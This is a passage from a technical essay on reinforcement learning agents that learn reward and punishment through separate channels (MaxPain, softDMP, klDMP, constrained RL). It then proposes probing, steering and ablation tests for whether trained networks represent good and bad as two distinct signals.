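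In such tasks, zero is the reward the agent receives on every step after the episode ends, so a negative reward is worse than the episode being over. (The shift would be harmless again if the designer also gave the agent $c$ on every step after the end, forever.) But an outcome can be bad without carrying a negative reward. In CoinRun, a platform game with no negative rewards, an agent that dies misses the reward it would have earned by finishing the level.

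### Splitting value in two

Once a baseline is fixed, any reward can be written as $r = r^+ + r^-$, where $r^+$ is never negative and $r^-$ is never positive. For a fixed policy, value splits the same way:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = V_+^{\pi}(s) + V_-^{\pi}(s).$$

The split is exact because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For the risky square in the lava grid, if the next step determines the outcome, $V_+ = 0.5$ and $V_- = -0.5$.

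The two parts need not correspond to good and bad. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split rewards by source. In a game about landing a spacecraft, for example, there are separate components for landing, crashing, using fuel and staying upright. If $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, then

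$$R = \sum_i w_i R_i \quad\text{implies}\quad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on component $i$. Their agent has a network with one output per component and adds the outputs up to choose its actions.

Learning a separate estimate for each reward component was harder than learning only the total. On eight simulated control tasks, the simplest version did significantly worse than soft actor-critic, the standard agent it was based on. It caught up after two changes, one of which handled cases where improving the estimate for one component made another worse. The final version slightly outperformed the standard agent overall. Given this added difficulty, there is no obvious reason why a network trained only on the total would learn the components separately.

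### Left or right

Consider an agent with a single choice:

| Action | Reward | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +10 | −9 | 1 |
| Right | +2 | 0 | 2 |

One agent stores only the totals, 1 and 2, while another stores both parts and gets the same numbers by adding them. Both agents go right, so nobody could tell them apart by watching.

Suppose someone removes the harm on the left and tells both agents. The agent with both parts sets the weight on harm to zero, compares 10 with 2, and goes left on its next turn. The other agent can't recover the 10 from the 1, so it keeps going right until it happens to explore the left again. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for left rises from 1 to 1.9 after that visit and to 2.71 after a second, which is finally higher than the 2 for right.

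The advantage is smaller in longer tasks. MacGlashan and colleagues' method can re-evaluate the current policy under any weights without learning new predictions, but that policy may perform poorly under the new weights. An agent that has always avoided a lava field may also have very little data about the rewards on the other side.

This is more complicated when the agent can see the harm. A network trained on totals in many grids might go left as soon as the lava disappears from the picture, because it has learned that grids like the new one have a high total. It would need to detect lava to do this, but it wouldn't need to evaluate harm separately.

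### Optimising the parts separately

The split is exact when both parts refer to the same policy, but not when each part is calculated as if the agent will do whatever is best for that part alone.

Suppose the left-or-right choice is inside a room, and outside the room the agent can take a sure reward of 5 instead of going in. The best total available inside is 2, so the agent should take the 5. But a reward estimate optimised alone assumes the agent will go left, and values the room at 10. A harm estimate optimised alone assumes the agent will go right, and values it at 0. The sum is 10, so the agent walks in, and once inside the best it can get is 2. In general,

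$$\max_a\,[Q_+(a) + Q_-(a)] \;\le\; \max_a Q_+(a) + \max_a Q_-(a),$$

and the two sides differ whenever the parts favour different actions.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared two standard learning rules for agents made of several learners, each with its own reward. A central program adds up the learners' action values. Q-learning updates each learner's estimates as if that learner could choose the next action itself, which produces the mistake with the room and leads to suboptimal behaviour overall. Sarsa instead uses the action that the whole agent takes next, so the learners would record 2 and 0 for the room, and the combined agent learns the best policy.

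The error may be tolerable in practice. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the sum of separately optimised values as a low-fidelity approximation that takes little computation and has worked well in experiments. For hazards, it also describes taking the lowest of the values for the things to be avoided instead of adding them.

### Two predictors instead of one

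A learner with only one value estimate can treat a signal that cancels a reward as a punishment. *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (Connor and Trappenberg, 2013) starts from a classic animal experiment in which a stimulus, such as a light, is followed by a reward, but the light and a tone together are followed by nothing. A linear learner fits this by giving the light a weight of +1 and the tone a weight of −1. Given the tone alone, it then predicts −1, a punishment, although nothing bad has ever followed the tone. Likewise, it treats a signal that cancels a punishment as a reward. Such a signal may well bring relief when a threat is present, but it should have a value of zero when there is no threat.

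Connor and Trappenberg's solution is to train one predictor on rewards and another on punishments, set any negative prediction to zero, and subtract:

$$V = [\text{predicted reward}]^+ - [\text{predicted punishment}]^+.$$

The tone can still cancel the reward that the light predicts, but the prediction for the tone alone is now zero, because negative predictions are set to zero. Without that step, two linear predictors make much the same mistakes as one.

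In their simulation, each example had four features between 0 and 1: a reward signal, a punishment signal, and a canceller for each. The learners trained on fifty examples. When few of these had a canceller stronger than its signal, the single-output learners, including a small neural network, made large errors on new examples that did. The paired predictors did much better on them. The non-linear single-output learners improved when trained on more such examples, so a single output doesn't make the right answer impossible to learn.

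The simulation's design favours the paired predictors, though. Connor and Trappenberg generated the outcomes with a formula that has the same structure as their solution, and the paired predictors saw rewards and punishments separately during training, while the others saw only the net amount. The learners also had no actions to choose, so the simulation tests prediction but not avoidance.

### Split Q-learning

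Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2020), in *A Story of Two Streams*, a paper first posted in 2019, keep one table of action values for rewards and another for punishments. After each step the reward table changes by

$$Q^+(s,a) \leftarrow \lambda_+ Q^+(s,a) + \alpha\left[w_+ r^+ + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^+(s',a') - Q^+(s,a)\right],$$

where $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $w_+$ sets how much new rewards count, and $\lambda_+$ sets how much of the old estimate survives. The punishment table follows the same rule with its own $w_-$ and $\lambda_-$. The agent takes the action with the highest sum. Because both tables use the maximum over next actions, each one assumes that it will get its own way later, so the agent can make the mistake with the room.

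Separate reward and punishment channels are attractive because each can be adjusted independently. Lin and colleagues use this to imitate psychiatric and neurological conditions, though they stress that the imitation is loose. Their "chronic pain" agent gives new rewards half the normal weight and keeps a full memory of punishments. In Pac-Man, it hid in a corner far from the ghosts and ignored the dots nearby, even though it lost a point with each step. The same imbalance can sometimes help. In a gambling task with four decks of cards, where the decks with bigger wins also have bigger losses and lose money overall, this agent earned the most under one of the two payoff schemes.

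### MaxPain and the worst case

Elfwing and Seymour introduced MaxPain in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017). They argued that learning best-case predictions, as Q-learning does, doesn't always produce the safest behaviour. MaxPain splits the reward by sign, with $r^+ = \max(r, 0)$ and $r^- = \min(r, 0)$, and moves its two estimates towards different targets:

$$Q^+:\; r^+ + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^+(s',a'), \qquad Q^-:\; r^- + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^-(s',a').$$

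The punishment estimate for an action is a prediction of how much punishment the agent would receive if it took that action and then sought punishment from then on. The agent favours actions with lower estimates.

Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, show what the minimum adds. They use a U-shaped maze in which the agent receives −0.1 for hitting a wall and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the estimate uses the maximum, every square has a value of 0, because an agent can avoid hitting walls forever from anywhere. The values say nothing about where the walls are. With the minimum, a square beside a wall has a value of

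$$\frac{-0.1}{1-0.9} = -1,$$

since the agent could hit the wall on every step. A square one step further away has a value of 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and the next one −0.81. The estimate now works as a map of danger, and an agent can use it to keep its distance.

But the map doesn't predict what will happen to the agent. A careful agent standing by a wall expects no punishment, while $Q^-$ gives −1. The sum of $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ is therefore not the value of any policy the agent follows.

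Splitting rewards by sign also causes problems. After the shift from +1, 0, −1 to +2, +1, 0, no negative rewards remain to train the punishment estimate, although the best policy in an endless task is unchanged. If the +10 and −9 on the left arrive in the same step, MaxPain receives only their sum, +1, and treats it as pure reward. Lin and colleagues avoid this second problem in their gambling task by giving the agent the win and the loss separately.

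According to Elfwing and Seymour, MaxPain explored more safely and learned better early on, in a grid world and in a task that involved driving a car up a hill. Lin and colleagues, however, compared MaxPain with split Q-learning and reported that MaxPain "performed poorly" at playing games. They also reported that split Q-learning outscored ordinary Q-learning in all four versions of their Pac-Man task.

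MaxPain did better in another test in the same paper. Over 100 randomly generated gambles, it had the highest average win rate of eight methods, at 55.7 percent, followed by ordinary Q-learning at 55.1 percent. Standard split Q-learning averaged 40.5 percent and lost to MaxPain in 74 of the 100 gambles. Across the tests, neither two-channel method was reliably better than the other.

### Deep MaxPain and smoother estimates

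Deep MaxPain replaces the tables with neural networks. It also combines the two sides differently, by mixing policies instead of adding values. Writing $\beta$ for a positive number that sets how strongly the agent favours better actions, the reward-seeking and pain-avoiding policies are

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^+(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^-(s,a)},$$

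and the agent acts on the mixture $w\,\pi_+ + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{avoid}}$, with $w$ between 0 and 1.

Mixing policies can give a different answer from adding values. Suppose there is no discounting and the harm on the left comes one step after the reward, so that splitting by sign keeps both. With $\beta = 1$, the reward-seeking policy goes left 99.97 percent of the time and the pain-avoiding policy goes right 99.99 percent of the time. With $w = 0.5$, the agent goes left about half the time, although right has the higher total. Applying the same rule to the totals would send it left only 27 percent of the time. In the robot experiments described below, $w$ switches to whichever channel, reward or pain, has the larger value at that moment. Such an agent would go left every time, because the reward of 10 is larger than the harm of 9.

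Wang and Uchibe's 2024 agent, soft Deep MaxPain or softDMP, replaces the maximum and minimum with a smooth average over the available actions,

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} e^{\eta\, Q(s,a)}\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This approaches the maximum as $\eta$ becomes large and positive, the ordinary mean as $\eta$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $\eta$ becomes large and negative. Take a spot where four moves are worth 0 and the fifth, into a wall, is worth −1. The maximum is 0, the mean is −0.2 and the minimum is −1. The reward side of softDMP uses a positive $\eta$ and the punishment side a negative one.

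Agents like this learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. An agent that is good at avoiding pain adds few painful experiences to it, so SoftDMP keeps two buffers. It assigns each experience to the punishment buffer with probability $\pi_-/(\pi_- + \pi_+)$, where $\pi_-$ is the probability that a pain-seeking policy would have taken the same action. A network trained on a single reward may also run short of harmful experiences as it improves.

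Wang and Uchibe tested these agents on a simulated wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, which had to find a red cylinder in each of three mazes using a camera and a laser scanner. The robot received a reward of 5 for reaching the cylinder and a penalty of 0.5 for hitting a wall. SoftDMP took shorter routes and had fewer collisions than Deep MaxPain. But smoothing also helped agents with only one value estimate. Soft Q-learning, which applies the smooth average to a single reward, beat the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses the maximum. With $\eta = 0$, soft Q-learning avoided collisions very well in two of the three mazes.

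So some of the caution came from a less optimistic estimate rather than from the separation. A plain average over moves is lower near a wall because some of the moves hit it. Wang and Uchibe also found that the methods' relative performance depended on their settings.

### Coupled policies

In softDMP, the reward side and the punishment side learn independently and meet only when the agent acts. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let each side affect what the other learns. Their agent, klDMP, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reward side maximises its return minus a penalty of $1/\eta$ times the divergence from the pain-avoiding policy. With $\eta > 0$ for both sides, this leads to

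$$\pi_+(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q^+(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_+(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q^-(s,a)}.$$

A small $\eta$ means strong coupling. Each side's policy also affects the other's value estimates. When the reward side evaluates a new state, it gives more weight to moves that the pain-avoiding policy is likely to make.

In the left-or-right case with $\eta = 1$, the reward-seeking policy would go left almost every time without the coupling, but with it the policy goes right 73 percent of the time. This is because a pain-avoiding policy based on harm alone is proportional to $e^{-9}$ for left and 1 for right. Multiplying the policies adds the values together, so the reward-seeking policy is proportional to $e^{-9} \times e^{10} = e$ for left and $1 \times e^{2}$ for right.

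Early in training, the coupling can hurt learning because the two policies become confident before their value estimates are accurate, and each then narrows what the other learns. Wang and Uchibe therefore blend each policy with random choice in a proportion $\epsilon$. In a small grid with $\epsilon = 0$, information about the walls hardly spread through the punishment estimate, and the agent took risky shortcuts. With $\epsilon$ between 0.3 and 0.6, it balanced speed and safety better.

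They then returned to the three robot mazes, with the same rewards of +5 and −0.5 and five runs per agent. As before, the agent acted on a mixture with weight $w$, and here the larger value controlled the agent's actions.

| Agent | Value estimates | Settings | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | One | Maximum | Longest routes and most collisions |
| Soft Q-learning | One | $\eta = 0$ | Much safer than DQN, but long routes |
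| softDMP | Two | $\eta = 10{,}000$ | Collisions fell fast early on; short routes, but variable collision rates in the three-room maze |
| klDMP | Two, coupled | $\eta = 1{,}000$, $\epsilon = 0.6$ | Competitive routes and steadier collision rates than softDMP; slightly slower early learning |

The comparison may favor klDMP because Wang and Uchibe searched for its best settings on these tasks but took the other agents' settings from earlier work. They ran softDMP with $\eta = 10{,}000$, whereas in their 2024 paper they got their best results with separate buffers at 100 or 1,000, depending on the maze. Both softDMP and klDMP have two channels, so the difference in their results is evidence about how to connect the channels, not about whether to have them.

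### How much weight to give punishment

Any agent that combines two channels needs a weight between them, and a badly chosen weight can cancel the benefit. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate estimate of punishment to an ordinary agent that learns from the combined reward. A weight $\omega$ sets how strongly this "fear" estimate pushes the agent towards withdrawing. In a grid with a goal worth +1 and painful squares worth −0.1, raising $\omega$ to 0.5 reduced the pain the agent suffered while learning but increased the number of steps it needed. At 0.9, the agent lost track of the goal and did badly on both measures.

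They had more success with a weight that rises when outcomes are surprising and falls as the agent learns what to expect. This agent was almost as safe as the one with $\omega = 0.5$ and considerably faster. Its weight settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because one move in ten went astray at random, so some surprise always remained.

Even then, a separate fear estimate can make an agent miss a reward that is worth the pain. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1, and the right arm held a reward of 1 behind a painful stretch that subtracted at least 0.5, which left the right arm slightly better overall. An agent without the fear estimate went to each arm about equally often. Agents with a fixed level of fear learned less about the larger reward the stronger that fear was. This is a mistake if the goal is total reward, though it might be what one wants from a robot that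 can't survive much damage.

Other models also suggest that separate punishment learning helps mainly during exploration. *Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning* describes a model with two opposing units, one for reward and one for punishment. After hitting the walls of a passage a few times, the model generalised the punishment to nearby places and kept to the middle. It corrected this overgeneralisation as it found that some of those places were safe.

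A robot may also benefit from sensing damage without treating it as negative reward. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter found that a robot's network learned better and made fewer errors when it received a pain signal as an extra input. Punishment as designers typically use it could make every relevant measure worse. The pain input gave the network information about harm without requiring a second system to evaluate it.

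### Harm as a cost with a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning takes harm out of the reward altogether. The designer defines a separate cost $k$ and a limit $d$, and the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t k_t\Big] \le d.$$

Unlike a negative reward, a cost can't be offset by a larger reward. Suppose going left gives a reward of 10 and has a cost of 9, while going right gives a reward of 2 and has no cost. If the limit on average cost is 0, the agent must go right, even if the reward on the left rises to 1,000. If the limit is 4.5, it can go left half the time. If the limit is 9, it goes left every time, even though subtracting cost from reward would favour going right, because costs within the limit don't affect its choice.

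Many methods enforce the limit by training on $r - \lambda k$ and raising $\lambda$ whenever the average cost is too high. At any given moment, the policy therefore learns from a single number. Unlike the weight in an ordinary penalty, $\lambda$ changes, so the agent needs to track cost separately from reward. MaxPain and its successors have no limit on cost. Wang and Uchibe (2026) write that safe reinforcement learning focuses on preventing failures, whereas agents like theirs focus on learning from them.

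*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) argues that designers can keep a single reward signal if they choose a better penalty. In one example, an unsafe state is one step from the start, the goal is two steps away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also only 1, the best policy is to go there, because this ends the episode sooner. The agent in the lava grid behaved the same way after 1 was subtracted from every reward. If the penalty for the unsafe state is more than 2, the agent goes to the goal.

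They derive the threshold for tasks without discounting in which unsafe states end the episode:

$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards, $D$ is the longest average time to finish from any state under any policy that finishes, and $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. $C$ is 1 when each action has only one possible result. In the example, the threshold is (−1 − 0) × 2/1 = −2. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any penalty harsher than this threshold, the best policy minimizes the chance of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are.

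In simulated navigation tasks, an agent that estimated this penalty as it learned could reach its goals while avoiding hazards. Constrained agents often entered the hazards, even when their cost limit was zero. Harsh penalties slow learning, but for harms that end the episode, an agent trained on a single reward signal can be as safe as the environment allows. Safe behaviour is therefore not evidence that an agent has two channels.

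### Using these agents to check interpretability methods

Separate channels can help an agent adapt when a harm disappears, explore more safely, or learn from little data. These agents are not evidence that a network would develop such channels unprompted, because in every case the designers built in the separation, through separate rewards, separate estimates or a rule that splits rewards by sign. An agent trained on a fixed total gains less from separate channels. As long as the balance between reward and harm never changes, remembering the totals, 1 and 2, works as well as remembering all four numbers.

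The agents could still be useful as known positives because they were built with separate channels. Before applying a probe or an ablation to an ordinary agent, researchers could check that the method finds the two channels in klDMP and finds no such separation in a network that has only one. If the method fails on klDMP, a negative result on the ordinary agent would be little evidence that it lacks separate representations.

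MacGlashan and colleagues' agent would be a particularly good test case because it comes with a measure of how much each component affects decisions. They compute this measure, called influence, by removing one component from the sum and measuring how far the preferred action moves. In the left-or-right case, removing harm changes the action from right to left, so harm has a strong influence. If both sides carried a harm of 9, removing it would change nothing, so its influence would be zero, even though the harm estimate would be just as large and a probe could read it just as easily. Researchers could therefore check whether an ablation's effects match the known influence.

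Passing such a test would be only a minimum requirement. In klDMP, the two channels share the layers that process camera and laser data, then split into separate branches, so researchers know where to look. A network that developed two channels through training could spread them across the same units, which would make them harder to find. MaxPain's punishment estimate also represents how bad things could get, so a method tuned to detect it might miss a network that represents only expected harm.

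## Hypotheses about trained networks and the tests that tell them apart

The opponent models of the brain suggest five hypotheses about a network trained on a single reward:

1. Two-channel coding: the network represents good and bad as two quantities that can both be high at once.
2. Mutual inhibition: raising either signal lowers the other.
3. Double dissociation: removing one signal impairs avoidance but not pursuit, and removing the other impairs pursuit but not avoidance.
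4. Rebound: when a strong good or bad input ends, the network swings to the opposite state for a while.
5. Separate coupling to action: the reward signal promotes acting and the punishment signal promotes holding back, even where that is the wrong response.

All five hypotheses are inferences from work on animals, and the people who built the models didn't make these claims about trained networks. Several authors have proposed the first hypothesis for brains. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, argues that good and bad valence are two distinct kinds of representation, processed in largely distinct networks. Vicario (2013), in *Uncovering the neurochemistry of reward and aversiveness*, describes a similar argument by Fiorillo, based on dopamine cells that respond to rewards but not to aversive events. The third hypothesis is the closest to existing work on artificial networks. Saha, Bergen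 and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations between pairs of tasks, though not between reward and harm.

### Measuring from neutral

Suppose a layer computes two numbers. Neutral inputs give (0, 0) and rewarded inputs give (3, 0). Punished inputs give (−3, 0) under single-axis coding and (0, 3) under two-channel coding.

A probe trained to tell rewarded inputs from punished ones works perfectly under both single-axis and two-channel coding. The rewarded average minus the punished average is (6, 0) under single-axis coding, and the rewarded, neutral and punished inputs score 3, 0 and −3 along that direction. Under two-channel coding the difference is (3, −3) and the scores are about 2.1, 0 and −2.1, so neutral is still in the middle. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) points out that fitting one direction to positive and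 negative labels necessarily gives the result a sign.

To tell the two codings apart, one has to compare each kind of input with neutral. Write $r$, $p$ and $n$ for the average activations on rewarded, punished and neutral inputs. The cosine

$$\frac{(r-n)\cdot(p-n)}{\lVert r-n\rVert\,\lVert p-n\rVert}$$

is 1 when the two differences point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Here it is −9/9 = −1 under single-axis coding and 0/9 = 0 under two-channel coding. A value near −1 would count heavily against the first hypothesis, and a value near 0 would support it, subject to some further checks.

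In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for sentence sentiment in a small text-embedding model. The vectors from negative to neutral and from neutral to positive pointed in broadly similar directions, as a single axis predicts, but the neutral sentences lay off to one side, so the data formed a curve. To measure the offset, they took the vector from negative to neutral and removed the part along the line from negative to positive. In the two-number example, this leaves nothing under single-axis coding and (−1.5, −1.5) under two-channel coding.

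Neutral inputs can have properties of their own, so an offset doesn't prove that there are two channels. Lyngbaek and colleagues suggest that this is true of their neutral sentences. In people, too, feeling neutral seems to be more than the absence of good and bad feelings. *Does Neutral Affect Exist?* describes participants who reported feeling neutral and strongly negative at the same time. Repeating the test with several kinds of neutral input would be safer.

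The choice of baseline also matters. If a researcher subtracts from each group the average of the other two, instead of neutral alone, two-channel coding gives differences of (3, −1.5) and (−1.5, 3). Their cosine is −0.8, which looks very much like a single axis. Noise can make badly estimated directions look like two channels instead, because two unrelated directions in a 256-dimensional space usually have a cosine close to 0. Researchers can check for this by estimating each direction from separate halves of the data and comparing the two estimates. They should also use different neutral examples for the two differences, since random error in a shared baseline raises the cosine.

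### When a right angle is misleading

Many networks use units that can't go below zero, so they need two units to carry any signed quantity. For a value $v$, one unit can carry $\max(v, 0)$ and the other $\max(-v, 0)$, so +3 gives (3, 0) and −3 gives (0, 3). Two-channel coding would give the same activations, but here the network has computed only one number. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) traces the split features of sparse autoencoders to the same constraint. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this sign splitting and notes that the resulting units are mutually exclusive.

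A mixed input, such as the risky square in the lava grid, can therefore distinguish a single value split across two units from two separate channels. If a single value is split, good and bad cancel before they reach the units, so both units stay at zero, whereas two separate channels would both be high.

Intensity can also produce a right angle between the reward and punishment directions, even when value lies on a single axis. Rewarded and punished events both tend to be more striking than neutral ones. Suppose the first coordinate is value and the second is intensity, so that rewarded inputs are at (3, 3) and punished ones at (−3, 3). The cosine between the two directions is (−9 + 9)/18 = 0 when they are measured from a dull neutral input at (0, 0). It is −1 when they are measured from an equally intense neutral input at (0, 3).

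In the table, the numbers are illustrative and the cosine uses the dull neutral input at (0, 0) as its baseline.

| What the network represents | Rewarded | Punished | Both at once | Intense but neutral | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1 |
| One axis split over two units | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| One axis plus intensity | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) | (0, 6) | (0, 3) | 0 |
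| Two channels | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The mixed input reveals the split axis but not the effect of intensity, because in both of the last two rows it lies at the sum of the positions of the rewarded and punished inputs. Only the intense neutral input distinguishes those rows.

Good examples of intense but neutral inputs are hard to find for people, so the brain-imaging study *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses* left out neutral material. Such inputs should be easier to build for a game-playing agent. For example, a teleporter that moves the agent to an equally good square greatly changes what happens next without changing the agent's prospects.

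A network might also use different schemes in different places. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* compared a model based on valence and arousal with one based on separate positivity and negativity, and the two models fitted activity in largely different parts of the brain. Finding a single axis in one layer of a network therefore wouldn't rule out two channels in another.

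### Do the signals inhibit each other?

To test for mutual inhibition, researchers can keep the input fixed, steer along the punishment direction in an early layer, and read the reward signal a few layers later. They can then repeat the test, steering along the reward direction and reading the punishment signal. The hypothesis gains support if raising each signal lowers the other. It fails if neither signal affects the other, or if only one does. Biology doesn't support a firm prediction, since serotonin can both inhibit and excite the dopamine system, according to *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood*.

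Overlap between the reward and punishment directions can look like inhibition. If their cosine is −0.5, adding 2 units along the punishment direction lowers the reading along the reward direction by 1 before the network does any further computation.

Rescaling can also lower the reward signal. Many networks adjust activations to a standard length between layers. Suppose the activations are (3, 0), where the first number is the reward signal, and steering adds 4 to the second. The result, (3, 4), has a length of 5, and scaling it back to a length of 3 gives (1.8, 2.4). The reward signal has dropped from 3 to 1.8 although nothing inhibits it. Adding 4 units in an unrelated direction would lower it by the same amount, so researchers should count only the drop beyond that as evidence of inhibition.

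### Removing one signal and sparing the other

To test for a double dissociation, researchers have to remove each signal in turn and measure both behaviours each time. The two behaviours need separate grids, because an agent that dies in the lava can't reach the goal. Researchers could measure pursuit in grids without lava, and avoidance in grids with no goal, where the lava spreads so that an agent can't survive by standing still.

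Suppose the intact agent succeeds 95 percent of the time on both. These invented numbers would be a double dissociation:

| Signal removed | Escapes the lava | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 40% | 93% |
| Reward | 92% | 35% |

If removing either signal damaged both behaviours about equally, that would count against the hypothesis. If only the first row were selective, the result would be a single dissociation, which is much weaker evidence because escaping lava may be harder than reaching a goal, so almost any damage would affect it first. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports only a single dissociation after removing units one at a time from a network that repeats real and made-up words, although the theory behind the test predicts two separate routes.

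A negative result can also come from removing single units when each signal is spread across several. If one unit carries goal + lava and another carries goal − lava, removing either unit damages both signals, even though adding or subtracting the two units recovers each signal separately.

Saha and colleagues found something like this in networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. They compared a task of responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with a task of picking the stronger of two stimuli. Their score for double dissociation rises with selective damage and falls with collateral damage. In networks built with tanh, a smooth function that levels off above and below zero, removing selected units scored 0.00. They then searched for rotations of the activations that would separate the tasks, and removing the resulting subspaces (sets of directions) scored 0.37. A more flexible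 search that allowed directions not at right angles reached 0.47. So a failure to find specialised neurons doesn't refute the third hypothesis. But an agent's estimates of lava and goal may be harder to separate than these two tasks, because both estimates bear on the same move, while the tasks had no computation in common.

Saha and colleagues trained their search to find subspaces sufficient for each task, then tested those subspaces by ablation on new data. Testing on new data matters because a search over many rotations could fit chance patterns in the training examples.

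A clean double dissociation would show that avoidance and pursuit depend on different parts of the network, but establishing two-channel coding would still require the mixed input. If a single signed value runs through two non-negative units, removing the unit for bad values impairs avoidance and removing the unit for good values impairs pursuit, so the table would look the same as it would with two channels. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) adds that Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits by graded damage to a network without separate modules, and that ablation can put a network into states that never occurred in training. Replacing a signal with its average value disrupts the network less than setting it to zero.

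The test could also miss a real evaluation. Carruthers argues that an animal's first urge to act and its valence have a common cause, and that neither produces the other. On his view, recognising a bear triggers the urge to run and, separately, the sense that the bear is bad. In a network built like that, the lava detector would drive the agent's moves directly while another signal represented how bad the lava was, so removing that signal would leave avoidance intact.

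### After a strong input ends

The fourth hypothesis applies only to networks that carry information from one step to the next. A network that processes each picture separately, with no memory, can't rebound from the previous one.

In a network with memory, researchers could expose the agent to danger for several steps, remove the danger, and record the signals until they settle. Under the opponent-process model, the agent's state should overshoot neutral in the good direction and then return to neutral, and the overshoot should grow with repeated exposure. A direct return to neutral would refute the hypothesis for that network.

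A rebound alone is weak support for a second, opposing process, because any signal that tracks change will reverse when a stimulus stops. Sennesh and Ramstead describe sensory cells in worms that seem to respond to the rate of change of the logarithm of their input. If the concentration of a harmful chemical is 1, 4, 4, 4 and 1 at successive moments, its logarithm changes by +1.39, 0, 0 and −1.39. The signal reverses at the end even though no second process opposes the first. This reversal lasts one moment and is the same size every time, whereas Solomon and Corbit's opponent process outlasts the stimulus and strengthens with use. But a single process that adapts slowly could produce both features, so the rebound is the least informative of the five tests.

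### Acting and holding back

Reward and punishment are logically independent of approach and withdrawal, but *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* notes that the brain links the two pairs. *Action versus valence in decision making* describes active avoidance, in which the subject must act to prevent a loss, as the most revealing case.

An agent could be given the four situations in Guitart-Masip and colleagues' button task: acting to gain, acting to avoid a loss, waiting to gain and waiting to avoid a loss. Researchers would steer along the punishment direction and record how the probability of acting changes, then do the same for reward. Suppose the agent acts half the time when only acting prevents a loss. If steering towards punishment lowers this to 30 percent, the signal promotes holding back regardless of the consequences, as the hypothesis predicts. If the figure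 rises to 70 percent instead, the signal helps the agent choose whatever prevents the loss, and the hypothesis fails. The waiting-to-avoid case can't separate these two accounts because both predict less action.

The training tasks also have to be balanced. If waiting was usually the right response to danger during training, the agent may have learned to freeze for that reason alone.

Drug experiments in animals show why this test should accompany the ablations. Benzodiazepines, a class of anti-anxiety drugs, can abolish the effect of punishment at doses that do not affect unpunished behaviour, which looks like half of a double dissociation. But the same drugs also help animals learn active avoidance, so *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* concludes that they probably weaken the suppression of behaviour and not the aversion itself. An ablation that makes an agent walk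 into lava could likewise have removed its ability to suppress actions.

### Controls for wording and steering

In language models, differences in topic or wording can be mistaken for differences in value. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) keeps the topic fixed and changes only whether the news is good or bad. Its results suggest that models process negative and positive valence at different depths, so a test of a single layer might detect only one of them.

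Comparing prompts with a shared baseline can hide differences in their wording. *Under Pressure* (2026) measured seven emotional framings against the same calm prompt, and the directions for seeking approval and for urgency had a cosine similarity of 0.957. The two framings may have the same effect on the model, or both directions may mostly represent the absence of calm.

Steering experiments need a comparison with other directions of equal size, because a big enough push in any direction can change behaviour. Random directions are the usual choice, but many of them may have no effect. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) instead uses directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow, and checks that most of them shift the model's answers about those properties. If steering towards "bad" makes a model avoid something and steering towards "outdoor" doesn't, the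 effect is more likely to come from valence. The equivalent control for ablation is to remove the same number of randomly chosen units. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), targeted removal consistently did more damage than random removal.

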